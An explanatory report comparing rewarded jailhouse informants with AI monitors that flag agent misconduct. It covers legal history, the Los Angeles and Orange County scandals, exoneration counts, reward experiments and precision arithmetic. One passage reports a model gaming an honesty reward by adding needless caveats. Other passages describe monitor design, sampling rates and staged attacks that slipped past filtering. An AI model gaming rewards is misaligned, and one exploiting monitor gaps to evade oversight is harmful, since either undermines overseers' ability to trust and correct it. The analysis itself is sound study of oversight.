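# False Accusations by Rewarded Witnesses and Rewarded AI Monitors

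## How witnesses are rewarded for testimony and how AI monitors work

A cooperating witness is a person facing criminal charges or punishment who testifies for the prosecution in return for a benefit, most often a lighter sentence. Prosecutors in the United States have long relied on cooperating witnesses, and some of these witnesses have lied and helped to convict innocent people. An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's outputs, actions or reasoning and reports suspected misconduct. In both cases, a separate fact-finder decides whether the accusation is true. In court this is a jury or judge, and at an AI company it is a human reviewer or another model. Both witnesses and monitors can be rewarded for making accusations. Lawyers and psychologists have studied the human practice for decades. There is little direct evidence on AI monitors rewarded per accusation, so claims about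 them are based largely on analogy with the human cases and inference from related experiments.

### Accomplices and jailhouse informants

A cooperating accomplice took part in the crime, or faces charges for it, and can describe events he claims to have seen. A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who testifies, usually in the hope of a benefit, about what another prisoner supposedly said in custody. The categories overlap, since an informant with charges pending is also a cooperating witness. A jailhouse informant need not know anything about the crime itself, because his evidence is typically a secondary confession, a claim that someone else admitted the offence to him. Mecikalski, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses*, contrast this with a primary confession, in which the defendant admits his own crime. They trace the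 use of jailhouse informants in American trials to the early 1800s.

American courts normally exclude hearsay, but the hearsay rule does not bar a secondary confession, in which a witness repeats a defendant's alleged admission. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. For example, a driver's friend who testifies that "she told me the other car ran the stop sign" is offering hearsay. The rule exempts a statement made by the opposing party and offered against that party, which in a criminal trial covers the defendant's statements when the prosecution offers them. The exemption allows the jury to rely on the reported words, but it does not establish that the defendant said them, which is usually the real dispute when the witness is a jailhouse informant.

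Constitutional objections have not kept such witnesses out either. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court accepted that a secret informer had a motive to lie, but held that cross-examination and proper jury instructions were enough protection. Twenty years later, as Mecikalski and colleagues recount, the Court allowed testimony from a prisoner whom police had asked to listen to his cellmate, because he had only listened and not asked about the crime. The fact-finder is therefore mostly responsible for detecting lies.

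### How a sentence reduction is earned

The standard federal reward for a witness is a shorter sentence in return for "substantial assistance" in investigating or prosecuting another person. *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure* (Robertson and Winkelman, 2017) lists other rewards that American prosecutors can offer, including immunity, dropped charges, cash, a transfer to a prison nearer the witness's family, and better food or cigarettes. The FBI paid one witness in a terrorism trial more than a million dollars.

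In a typical cooperation deal, prosecutors charge a defendant, sometimes adding charges they can later trade away. The defendant agrees to plead guilty and testify truthfully against someone else, and the government agrees to consider asking for a reduced sentence. The defendant usually testifies before receiving the benefit. Afterwards, the prosecutor decides whether the help was substantial and, if so, files a motion under section 5K1.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The judge then decides whether to reduce the sentence and by how much.

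The prosecutor's motion gives the bargain its force. When the guidelines were binding, a defendant without one had little chance of a sentence below the guideline range. The guidelines are now advisory and judges often go below them for other reasons, but a judge still needs the government's motion to go below a statutory minimum because of cooperation. The Sentencing Commission kept the departure for cooperation when it removed the manual's other departure provisions in 2025, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*. The witness has promised to tell the truth, but the lawyer who judges his performance has a case to win and may sincerely believe a false story that fits it.

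Federal judges granted the reduction for assistance in 5,423 of 66,036 cases in fiscal year 2025, or 8.2%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. The share was 11.1% in 2016. Without immigration cases, which make up more than a third of the total and end in such a reduction only 0.8% of the time, the 2025 share is about 13%. The share was 19.5% in drug trafficking cases, 23.5% in money laundering and 28.7% in bribery and corruption. Local practice also seems to matter a great deal, since 116 of 325 defendants received the reduction in North Dakota, compared with 2 of 504 in South Dakota. These figures cover assistance of every kind, including tips that never led to testimony. They exclude state courts and witnesses who testified hoping for a reduction but didn't receive one.

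### *United States v. Singleton*

For a few days in 1998, it looked as if rewarding witnesses for testimony might be a crime, even when prosecutors did it. Federal prosecutors in Kansas had charged Sonya Singleton with money laundering and conspiring to distribute cocaine. Her co-conspirator Napoleon Douglas agreed to testify against her in return for the government's promise not to prosecute him for related offences, and to tell his sentencing judge and a state parole board how far he had cooperated. Singleton's lawyer cited a federal statute that allows up to two years in prison for "whoever" gives, offers or promises "anything of value" to a witness "for or because of" testimony. The statute has no exception for truthful testimony.

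Three judges of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kansas, agreed with her on July 1. In *United States v. Singleton*, Kelly (1998) treated the promise of leniency as a reward that the statute forbade, and the panel reversed her conviction. The California Bar Journal reported that one critic called the ruling the work of "a court gone wild". Members of Congress began to consider an explicit exemption for prosecutors. Nine days after the ruling, the court decided on its own motion to rehear the case before all its judges.

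The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief of the United States* described the bargain as leniency "in return for truthful testimony". Singleton answered that anything of value gives a witness a strong motive to lie, whatever the agreement requires of him. The full court reversed the panel without settling that disagreement. In *United States v. Singleton*, Porfilio (1999) reasoned for the majority that a prosecutor acting within his office is the United States itself, that "whoever" refers to a being and not to a government, and that general statutes do not take an established power from the sovereign unless Congress makes this clear. Trading leniency for an accomplice's testimony was such a power, with roots in the English common law. The ruling does not protect a prosecutor who offers something the government does not traditionally grant.

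Judge Lucero reached the same result for a different reason. He thought the majority's reading of "whoever" would let a prosecutor pay for false testimony without breaking the statute. He considered the deal lawful because more specific laws passed by Congress, including the one on substantial assistance, override the general ban. This is the stronger ground because it rests on something Congress decided. Robertson and Winkelman also criticize the majority's reading, noting that "whoever" appears in the statute against destroying government records too, and no court has exempted prosecutors from that statute. Even so, at least ten other federal appeals courts have sided with the full court, and four have extended the exemption to payments of money.

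A witness may earn years of liberty by helping the prosecution but can lawfully earn almost nothing by helping the defendant. Robertson and Winkelman cite an Illinois defence lawyer whom the state's supreme court suspended for eighteen months for paying a police officer $50 to testify truthfully.

The argument for such deals is that some crimes have no other witnesses. Bribery and price-fixing usually happen in private, and the people who can describe the planning of a conspiracy are mostly the conspirators, who have every reason to keep quiet. Robertson and Winkelman quote a federal prosecutor who wrote that it is "a rare federal criminal trial" that can do without criminal witnesses. The sentencing figures fit this argument. Reductions are common in bribery and drug trafficking, where the participants all have something to hide, and rare in assault (3.0%), where a victim can normally testify.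 The figures also fit a less flattering explanation, that deals are common wherever long sentences and multiple defendants give prosecutors bargaining power. The argument from necessity is much stronger for accomplices than for jailhouse informants, who were not present at the crime and whose accounts of cell conversations are often impossible to check.

### What an AI monitor reads and reports

AI monitors mostly watch agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls, to other software. The record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results is called a transcript. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how separate models at AI companies review these transcripts and flag suspicious activity, after which human reviewers judge the flags and decide what to do. A flag is a monitor's report that a particular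 output or action is misconduct. Some monitors review actions after the fact, or "offline", while others check each action before it runs and can block it.

Anthropic runs a monitor inside Claude Code, its agent for programmers, that can block the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Routine actions, such as reading a file, go through unchecked. For other actions, the monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action, and they remove the results of tool calls because these may contain planted instructions. A fast first stage decides whether to block the action. If it decides to block, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can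 try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to the user. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most individual and team subscribers would get this monitor unless they chose otherwise.

Anthropic uses offline monitors to check how its own staff use AI agents. Its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview described one monitor that reads the agent's output and written reasoning, and another that also reads the prompts. Each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor, and people reviewed on the order of 50 transcripts a week across the whole system. According to a commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the prompt-reading monitor sampled only 25%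 of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% or less of other traffic.

Such filtering loses some real cases. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of staged attacks in a day's traffic, four got through the second stage. The monitors also flagged two real incidents in which the agent had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a reviewer. Five planted cases are far too few to give a reliable rate. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of staged attacks that reach a human.

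### Training rewards and offered incentives

A "reward" for an AI model can be either a training reward or an offered incentive. A training reward is a score that a grader gives to the model's output. An algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. The model is not promised anything and need not be told that the score exists. An offered incentive is a reward promised in the model's instructions, with no change to its parameters. It can affect behaviour only through the model's response to that text, and it is gone once the text is removed.

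A witness's plea agreement most resembles an offered incentive, since he knows the terms and can reason about them before he speaks. A training reward is more like long experience of what gets rewarded. It can also go wrong without any intent to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ from what the designers wanted. During its training, Mythos Preview kept adding disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training partly for this reason. Rewarding a monitor for correct flags would carry the same risk if the grader could not tell correct flags from merely plausible ones. This is an inference, since Anthropic's accounts of its own monitors describe models working from written instructions and mention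 no reward per flag.

### False alarms, misses and precision

Three numbers describe how well a monitor accuses. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The miss rate is the share of real misconduct that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends on how common misconduct is as well as on the monitor. If *b* is the proportion of cases that are bad, *c* the proportion of bad cases caught (one minus the miss rate) and *f* the false alarm rate, then

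precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, a monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and has a 1% false alarm rate will correctly flag 9 transcripts and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

Now suppose that a reward for flagging makes the monitor more likely to flag doubtful cases, so that it catches 95% of the misconduct and its false alarm rate rises to 5%. True flags rise from 9 to 9.5 on average, false flags rise from about 100 to about 500, and precision falls to about 2%. Only about one in 800 of the extra flags is correct. These rates are invented, but the table shows how much precision depends on the number of guilty cases.

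| Bad transcripts in 10,000 | Share caught | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | about 500 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | about 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 950 | 450 | about 68% |

Criminal trials are presumably closer to the lower rows, because police and prosecutors have already screened the suspects, although nobody knows what proportion of defendants are guilty. A monitor reading ordinary office traffic is closer to the upper rows.

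How readily a monitor accuses can change a lot without any reward. In the Claude Code monitor, both stages use the same model and see the same material, but the first is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% for that stage alone, on 10,000 real tool calls, and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases of overreach, and the second stage differs in reasoning at length as well as in its instructions. If one tool call in a thousand were bad, about 17% of the calls flagged by the full system would be bad.

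How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm in Claude Code usually makes the agent retry once. When flags go to people, false alarms take up their attention, which declines with repetition. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands one at a time, and included one plainly dangerous command in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were reviewing requests for permission rather than accusations, so their results apply to reviewers of flags only by analogy. Anthropic's checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, provide a more direct case. Automated monitors had flagged some environments as flawed, and Anthropic found that human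 reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of those flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

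## The Los Angeles jail informants and the exoneration record

During the 1980s, some prisoners in the Los Angeles County jails regularly invented other people's confessions and traded them for early release. The practice became a public scandal in October 1988, when Leslie Vernon White, a convicted kidnapper, robber and car thief, showed sheriff's detectives how he could fake the confession of a murder defendant he had never met. White had already been a witness in more than a dozen felony cases in the county, many of them murder cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Figure in Jail Informant Probe Sentenced to Prison*.

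### Leslie White's method

White started with a jail telephone and the defendant's last name. He called officials who knew about the case, posing as a bail bondsman, a police officer and a prosecutor, and asked them for information. *Abolishing Jailhouse Snitch Testimony* (Covey, 2014) lists the sheriff's information bureau, the county coroner and the district attorney handling the case among the offices that helped him. White also had to show that the defendant had had a chance to confess to him. He could arrange to travel to or from court with the man, and in the demonstration he created a false record of the two being in jail together. He could then take a detailed confession to a detective or prosecutor and propose a deal. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the calls took less than an hour. White later repeated the demonstration for the television programme *60 Minutes*.

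Until then, the authorities had judged whether an informant was telling the truth by checking whether he knew facts that only the criminal should know and whether he had ever been in jail with the defendant. White could arrange to pass both checks. An informant may have learned the details of a crime from a newspaper, a clerk on the telephone or a detective rather than from the defendant.

In December 1987, White had described in open court how informants fabricate confessions, and nobody acted on it. The prosecutor who heard him did not believe White and so did not tell his superiors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jail Informer First Told of Scam in '87* (1988). Other prosecutors had been willing to believe White when he reported confessions, although the Los Angeles police had kept him on a list of undesirable informants for years, according to another Los Angeles Times article (1988).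 White eventually admitted committing perjury 12 times, and another informant admitted doing so five times.

### The trade in confessions

White was one of many informants in the county's jails, which held between 50 and 100 at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jailhouse Snitches* (1989), which drew on three months of interviews and the records of dozens of cases. Prisoners called reporting someone's confession "booking" him, and working on a story together "getting in the car", where the car meant the ride home. Informants kept files of newspaper articles, stole legal papers from other men's cells, posed as jailhouse lawyers offering free advice, and bought details from one another for money, candy or cigarettes. After a police detective was murdered in 1985, as many as 25 informants offered information.

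The informant Sidney Storch was a cheque forger with at least three felony convictions in California, but he had spent only seven months in state prison there. He had told the authorities at least a dozen times that he was present when an inmate confessed. In recorded telephone calls in 1987, he coached a prisoner on how to invent a confession by a jailed police officer and offered to look up the newspaper stories at the library.

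Prosecutors and defence lawyers counted more than 200 defendants in the county against whom informants had testified over about ten years. Nobody knows how many of the confessions the informants reported were false. The newspaper identified three cases in which fabricated confessions had led to wrongful charges or detention, and in many others its reporters could not tell whether the confession was real.

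Prosecutors could use an informant even if they did not believe him. In one case, Israel Issacs told the authorities that he had seen Jose Calderin commit a murder outside a bar. A lawyer pointed out that Issacs had been in jail at the time. Issacs then said that Calderin had confessed to him in jail, which was also impossible, and finally that he had heard Calderin confess over the telephone. The prosecutor knew that the story had changed but put Issacs on the stand at a preliminary hearing in 1984, and the judge ordered Calderin to stand trial. That same day, the prosecutor wrote in an internal report that Issacs was a liar whom no reasonable juror would believe. Calderin spent ten weeks in jail before the prosecutor gave up the case. Issacs got out early because another prosecutor told a judge that he had helped with a different investigation, though that prosecutor rated his credibility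 at zero out of ten.

### The grand jury investigation

After White's demonstration, a county grand jury investigated for a year. It heard 120 witnesses, including six self-described jailhouse informants, according to the California Commission on the Fair Administration of Justice's *Report and Recommendations Regarding Informant Testimony*.

Covey recounts that the grand jury's 1990 report described an "informant system" based on an unwritten understanding about what informants would get for testifying. Jailers housed known informants in a separate "K-9 unit". Police officers and prosecutors who needed more evidence against a defendant could ask jailers to put him there, and the jailers routinely agreed. Several informants might then report within hours that he had confessed. In one instance, an informant left a message for the detective within a day of a prisoner's arrival, and about two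 days later the detective interviewed three informants who all claimed to have incriminating information.

Some informants testified that police officers and prosecutors had helped them to lie. They said officials had given them arrest reports, trial transcripts and case files, taken them to crime scenes, or told them the facts. These witnesses had poor credibility, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But the grand jury also had extensive documents, and its main criticism of prosecutors did not require proof that anyone had knowingly supplied a false story. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the grand jury's conclusion that the district attorney's office had known, or should have known, that informants were frequently committing perjury. The Los Angeles Times' *Limited use of jail informants urged* quotes the grand jury as saying that the office had "failed to fulfill the ethical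 responsibilities required of a public prosecutor".

By August 1990 the district attorney's office had conceded that two convicted men deserved new trials. One was Arthur Grajeda, who had been sentenced to 32 years to life. The Los Angeles Times' *D.A. Admits Murder Trial Was Unfair* (1990) reports that prosecutors had failed to give his lawyers damaging information about an informant, a failure they called unintentional. The office also restricted its use of jail informants so tightly that it now rarely calls them as witnesses.

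### Orange County, 2007 to 2016

A murder case later exposed a similar operation in neighbouring Orange County. In October 2011 Scott Dekraai shot and killed eight people at a salon. He confessed to detectives soon after his arrest, but prosecutors wanted the death penalty and worried that he would blame post-traumatic stress disorder. In jail, a prisoner named Fernando Perez asked him about the shooting, and Dekraai talked at length. Deputies then wired Dekraai's cell and sent Perez back to the cell next door.

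Prosecutors described Perez as a passive listener who wanted nothing in return. Dekraai's lawyer happened to be defending another man who had supposedly confessed to Perez, and he recognized the name. The judge ordered prosecutors to hand over records, which showed that Perez had been working as an informant for more than a year in exchange for benefits. Later hearings uncovered a 1,157-page log in which jail deputies had noted their work with informants. The judge found that two deputies had either lied or deliberately withheld evidence. He removed the district attorney's office from the case and eventually ruled out the death penalty.

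The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Orange County District Attorney's Office* (2022), which focuses on 2007 to 2016, concluded that deputies had repeatedly placed informants next to defendants they wanted to incriminate. Deputies moved prisoners between cells, arranged their recreation times and even chose cells that shared plumbing so that the men could talk through the pipes. They used informants in teams and used the same men in case after case. Informants received comforts in jail, and prosecutors reduced charges or requested lighter sentences for some of them. In a taped interview, one informant admitted that he had extracted a confession by threatening the defendant with gang retaliation. The prosecutor did not object and asked him to get in touch if he heard anything else.

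The federal investigators found different problems from those in Los Angeles. Informants acting for the police had questioned defendants who already had lawyers, which violated the right to a lawyer, and officials had withheld favourable evidence that they had a duty to give the defence. The investigators did not try to count false confessions. Dekraai's statements were on tape, and he was guilty. Orange County is therefore good evidence that officials went on placing, rewarding and concealing informants, but it does not show how often those informants lied.

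Five years earlier, the Orange County Grand Jury's *The Myth of the Orange County Jailhouse Informant Program* (2017) had acknowledged wrongdoing in individual cases but denied that an organized programme existed. That denial is hard to reconcile with the records the federal investigators describe, which include written plans for informant operations that senior jail officials had approved.

### Curtis Flowers and Odell Hallmon

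Prosecutors can keep using an informant even after he has testified for the other side. In July 1996 someone shot and killed the owner and three employees of a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi. Prosecutors tried Curtis Flowers, a former employee, six times over the next 24 years, though no physical evidence linked him to the crime. Courts overturned all four of his convictions.

Mecikalski and colleagues describe three informants in the Flowers case. At the first trial, two prisoners testified that Flowers had confessed to them, and both later admitted this was false. Odell Hallmon testified for the defence at the second trial. His sister had testified that she saw Flowers on the day of the murders, and Hallmon said he had persuaded her to lie for the reward money. At every later trial, he testified for the prosecution that Flowers had confessed to him in jail. Years later he also recanted,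 saying he had made everything up. All three said the prosecution had offered them incentives. Flowers was freed of all charges in September 2020, and the state agreed to pay him $500,000.

Hallmon's recantation would prove little on its own, since he had already changed his story once. But prosecutors knew before the third trial that he had given evidence for the defence, and they still presented him to four juries as a credible witness.

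### How often informants appear in exonerations

Several groups have counted how many exonerated people had an informant in their case. Their figures range from 8% to 46%, mostly because they counted different kinds of informant and different kinds of case.

The highest figure comes from the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University, which reviewed the first 111 people exonerated and released from American death rows after 1973. It found informants in 51 of the cases (45.9%). Covey notes that this count includes killers who testified to cast suspicion on someone else, though writers, including Mecikalski and colleagues, often cite it as a figure for jailhouse informants alone. For example, an Oklahoma court sentenced Ron Williamson to death and Dennis Fritz to life in prison for a murder, mainly on the word of jail informants. The California Commission on the Fair Administration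 of Justice reports that DNA from the crime matched one of the informants, who is now serving a life sentence for the murder.

Researchers put the share of DNA exonerations involving informants at either about 15% or about 20%, and the difference seems to depend on who counts as an informant. Heath, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes the Snitch Recants*, found jailhouse informants in 55 of the first 375 DNA exonerations collected by the Innocence Project, a legal organization that works to free innocent prisoners. The Innocence Project itself reported informants in one in five of the first 367 cases, almost the same set, but its count apparently included rewarded witnesses who were not in jail. In an earlier review of 250 DNA exonerations, the legal scholar Brandon Garrett found informants of some kind in 52 cases (21%), but jailhouse informants in only 28 (11%).

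| Who counted | Cases | Which informants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Wrongful Convictions | 111 death-row exonerations | All kinds, including the real killers | 45.9% |
| Garrett | 250 DNA exonerations | Jailhouse informants, accomplices and others | 21% |
| Innocence Project | 367 DNA exonerations | Jailhouse informants and apparently others | about 20% |
| Heath and colleagues | 375 DNA exonerations | Jailhouse informants only | 15% |
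| National Registry of Exonerations | 1,566 exonerations of all kinds | Jailhouse informants only | 8% |

The registry's 8% figure is from 2015. By the time of Heath and colleagues' study, the registry had more than doubled, to 3,290 cases. The figure is low partly because the registry covers all kinds of crime, while informants are most common in the most serious cases. In the DNA sample, 8 of the 55 defendants whose cases involved a jailhouse informant had received death sentences, compared with 13 of the other 320.

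ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals* counted murder exonerations in the registry by decade of conviction. Jailhouse informants played a part in 49 wrongful convictions from the 1980s, 53 from the 1990s, 30 from the 2000s and at least five from the 2010s. The decline may have little to do with better practice, since wrongful convictions often take decades to come to light.

### What the counts leave out

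These figures don't measure how likely a jailhouse informant is to lie, because that would require knowing how many informants testified in all and how many told the truth. Fifty-five cases with false testimony could come from a few hundred informants who mostly lied or from many thousands who mostly told the truth.

In 2006 prisoners had testified as informants in 17 of the 117 death penalty appeals that California's State Public Defender was handling, or about 15%. A defence lawyer told the Los Angeles grand jury that the share among all California death sentences was about a third. Both figures are lower than the national figure of 45.9% for wrongful death sentences, which suggests that informants are overrepresented in those cases. The comparison is rough, because the national figure uses a broader definition and covers other states. Outside the most serious cases, informants may be very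 rare. The Orange County district attorney's office told a review committee, IPPEC (2015), that it had used them in 3 of 8,625 felony cases that year, although this was after the scandal had broken.

Exonerations are also an unusual sample of wrongful convictions. A DNA exoneration requires preserved biological evidence and a lawyer willing to pursue the case. The counts miss most defendants who pleaded guilty because an informant was ready to testify. Defence lawyers said such pleas had occurred in scores of Los Angeles cases. The true number of wrongful convictions involving informants is therefore almost certainly higher than the known number, but nobody can say whether informants were involved in a larger share of all wrongful convictions than of exonerations.

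An informant's presence in a case also doesn't prove that he caused the conviction. Prosecutors have most reason to use an informant when their other evidence is weak, and a weak case against an innocent person may contain several other errors. The informant's role is clearest in the seven cases in Heath and colleagues' sample where he supplied the only evidence. Those seven men spent a total of 121 years in prison. In the other 48 cases, juries also had evidence such as a mistaken eyewitness, faulty forensic work or a false confession by the defendant.

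### What informants told juries about their rewards

In *The truth about snitches*, Neuschatz, DeLoach and colleagues (2021) analysed transcripts of testimony by 53 informants in 22 trials that ended in the conviction of someone whom DNA later cleared. Most were jailhouse informants for the prosecution, though the sample also included cooperating witnesses and some prisoners who testified for the defence. Most of the 53 had criminal records, and most gave testimony that contained inconsistencies.

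Among the jailhouse informants who testified for the prosecution, 72% denied receiving a benefit and 78% gave a reason for testifying that reflected well on them, such as wanting to do the right thing, according to Heath and colleagues' summary of the study. Only 12.5% of informants admitted to an incentive. Lawyers never asked 69% of the prosecution's informants whether they had testified in other cases. In one trial where the jury learned of an informant's earlier testimony, the prosecutor argued that his experience made him reliable.

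Some of these denials may have been technically true. Prosecutors often promise nothing before the trial, and the informant expects to be rewarded afterwards. In Los Angeles, some informants told juries that they expected only a letter saying they had cooperated. Jurors had no way of knowing what such a letter could do for an informant. When the Los Angeles Times (1989) asked the county's chief deputy district attorney whether these letters helped informants get out of jail, he answered, "Yes, I think they do."

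Because the defendants were innocent, the confessions that prosecution informants reported were almost certainly untrue. This does not quite prove that every informant invented one, since an innocent prisoner may boast about a crime or be misunderstood. But honest mistakes are a poor explanation for the Los Angeles cases, where the informants described how they made confessions up.

### Reward, details and a willing official

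Covey (2025), in *Manufacturing False Convictions*, studied cases from the National Registry in which false testimony from jailhouse informants had helped to convict innocent people. He found that this testimony was strongly linked to misconduct by law enforcement and was also correlated with false confessions by defendants. The link with misconduct may arise partly because hidden evidence gives a court a reason to reopen a case, which makes cases involving misconduct more likely to end in exoneration. But the link also fits the events in Los Angeles and Orange County, where officials did much more than listen to informants.

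A reward gives a prisoner a reason to accuse someone, and laboratory experiments suggest that a reward alone leads some people to lie. But the accusation is useful only if it contains convincing details and an official accepts it. The official who wants the accusation often also has the details and can arrange the reward. In Orange County, the same deputies chose where prisoners slept, handled the informants and gave them favours. An official can accept a false accusation without being corrupt. White counted on prosecutors' eagerness for a conviction, saying, "The key thing is they want to win."

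An informant's scheme can fail when the official does not need the accusation. In August 1988, a murder suspect known as Terry Craig was about to move to a cell beside the Los Angeles informants. According to a prisoner on the row, the informants were discussing who had the best story before Craig arrived. Three of them later offered evidence, and one produced a handwritten confession. The prosecutor decided that Craig had not written it, and she used none of the three at the preliminary hearing. She could be careful because she had another witness whose testimony was enough to send the case to trial.

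Once an informant has accused someone, he usually has more to lose by taking it back than by sticking to it. After the Los Angeles investigation, prosecutors charged only two informants with perjury, White and one other, and both had helped to expose the system. Covey compares this with a Chicago case in which six witnesses implicated a man in the killing of a police officer, then withdrew their statements and said the police had coerced them. Prosecutors charged five of the six with perjury, and all five pleaded guilty to avoid worse penalties.

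## Experiments in which witnesses are offered rewards to accuse

Unlike court records, experiments can show what witnesses would have said without a reward, because the researchers decide who receives an offer and know whether the accusation is true. Only a handful of experiments have studied rewarded accusations, and in most of them participants imagine themselves in legal trouble. The experiments all found that some people will falsely accuse another person in return for a benefit. Their results conflict on whether rewards also bring out true accusations that people would otherwise keep to themselves, which is the reason for rewarding witnesses.

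### A staged computer crash

Swanner, Beike and Cole (2010) ran the first behavioural study of whether people would give false secondary confessions. Each of the 129 participants did a computer exercise with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The computer then appeared to crash and lose its data, and the partner either admitted or denied having caused this. The researchers asked the participant to sign a statement that the partner had admitted causing the crash. They offered some participants an incentive to tell, and said that a faculty adviser would hear about the crash and that whoever had caused it would have to return for a second session. An accusation therefore seemed to have minor but real consequences for the partner.

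People signed more often when the partner had admitted causing the crash, according to the University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*. The incentive increased signing only among those who had heard a denial, for whom the statement was false. Beike had expected the incentive to draw out reluctant witnesses with something true to report. Instead, she said, it "brought forward not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic". The University of Arkansas account gives no signing rates, so it does not show how large these effects were.

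The incentive also changed how people described the partner's behaviour. Without an incentive, some signers added an excuse to the statement, such as that the speed of the test had led to an honest mistake, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers offered one. A rewarded accusation can therefore mislead even when the event happened, because the accuser may leave out facts in the other person's favour.

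Swanner and Beike then studied informants whose allegiance to the suspect gave them some reason to protect him. Again, the incentive increased false secondary confessions but not true ones. Robertson and Winkelman report that 60% of the participants who had heard a denial and had an incentive were willing to testify falsely. That figure alone does not show how many of them lied because of the incentive.

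People also make false accusations when they have nothing to gain. Newring and O'Donohue (2008), in *False Confessions and Influenced Witnesses*, staged a similar crash and questioned 26 student witnesses in the style of a police interview. The interviewer asked what had happened, asked for a written statement, went over it with the witness, and then asked how the witness explained the events. Raters judged that 12 of the 26 had falsely implicated another student by the end. The students received raffle tickets for taking part, whatever they said. The sample is small, but the result shows why an experiment on rewards needs a comparison group with no reward, which several of the later experiments lack.

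### Four rising offers

Robertson and Winkelman tested much larger rewards, but in an imagined case. In their first experiment, they asked 440 people online to imagine being charged with a minor felony, such as tax evasion or drunk driving, that carried a maximum penalty of three years in prison and $270,000 in fines and fees. In the story, detectives asked about a murder suspect in the next cell. They had a good deal of evidence against him but wanted more to ensure a conviction. The researchers modelled the suspect on Ron Williamson, the innocent man whom an Oklahoma court sentenced to death.

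The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In one, the participant had heard the suspect confess. In the other, the participant had heard no confession but knew the same details of the murder from news reports. Both groups therefore knew enough to give a convincing account.

A prosecutor then made up to four offers, each better than the last, and stopped when the participant accepted. At every stage a defence lawyer warned that false testimony was a serious crime. The researchers asked participants to type out their testimony, which meant inventing it if they had heard no confession.

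Of those who had heard no confession, 7% agreed to report one at the first offer, and 20% had agreed by the fourth. Among those who had heard a confession, the share willing to testify rose from 75% to 94%. Better offers therefore increased both false and true testimony, unlike the incentive in the computer experiment.

### How much a rewarded accusation is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. Here it is the share of people who would report a confession they had heard, divided by the share who would report one they had not heard. A ratio of 1 would mean the testimony was useless, because people would be equally likely to give it whether or not it was true. In the terms used earlier for monitors, the first share is one minus the miss rate and the second is the false alarm rate.

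| Best offer so far | Would report a real confession | Would report an invented confession | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sentence cut from three years to 12–24 months | 75% | 7% | 10.7 |
| A further cut in prison time and no fines | 78% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Full immunity | 92% | 15% | 6.1 |
| Full immunity and a few thousand dollars a month | 94% | 20% | 4.7 |

Witnesses were about 11 times as likely to agree to the testimony when it was true as when it was false at the lowest offer, and about 5 times as likely after the highest. The ratio fell because the number of liars nearly tripled, while the number of truthful witnesses could not grow much because most had agreed at the lowest offer. The 7% figure represents only about 15 people if the two groups were the same size, so the first ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 17.

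Suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant confessed to this witness. Testimony given for the lowest offer should raise that to about 91%, and testimony from a witness who had up to four offers should raise it to about 82%. If the juror starts at 10%, the results are about 54% and 34%.

Testimony is much weaker evidence if the juror knows that the witness turned down the first offer and accepted a later one. Between the first and last offers, another 19% of the truthful group and another 13% of the untruthful group agreed to testify, a ratio of only about 1.5.

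Rassin and Israëls (2014), in *False Confessions in the Lab*, call the same ratio "diagnostic value" and cite a proposal that the combined evidence in a case should reach at least 24. The ratio is far below 24 for all four offers. Under that standard, a rewarded witness could contribute to a conviction but could not support one alone.

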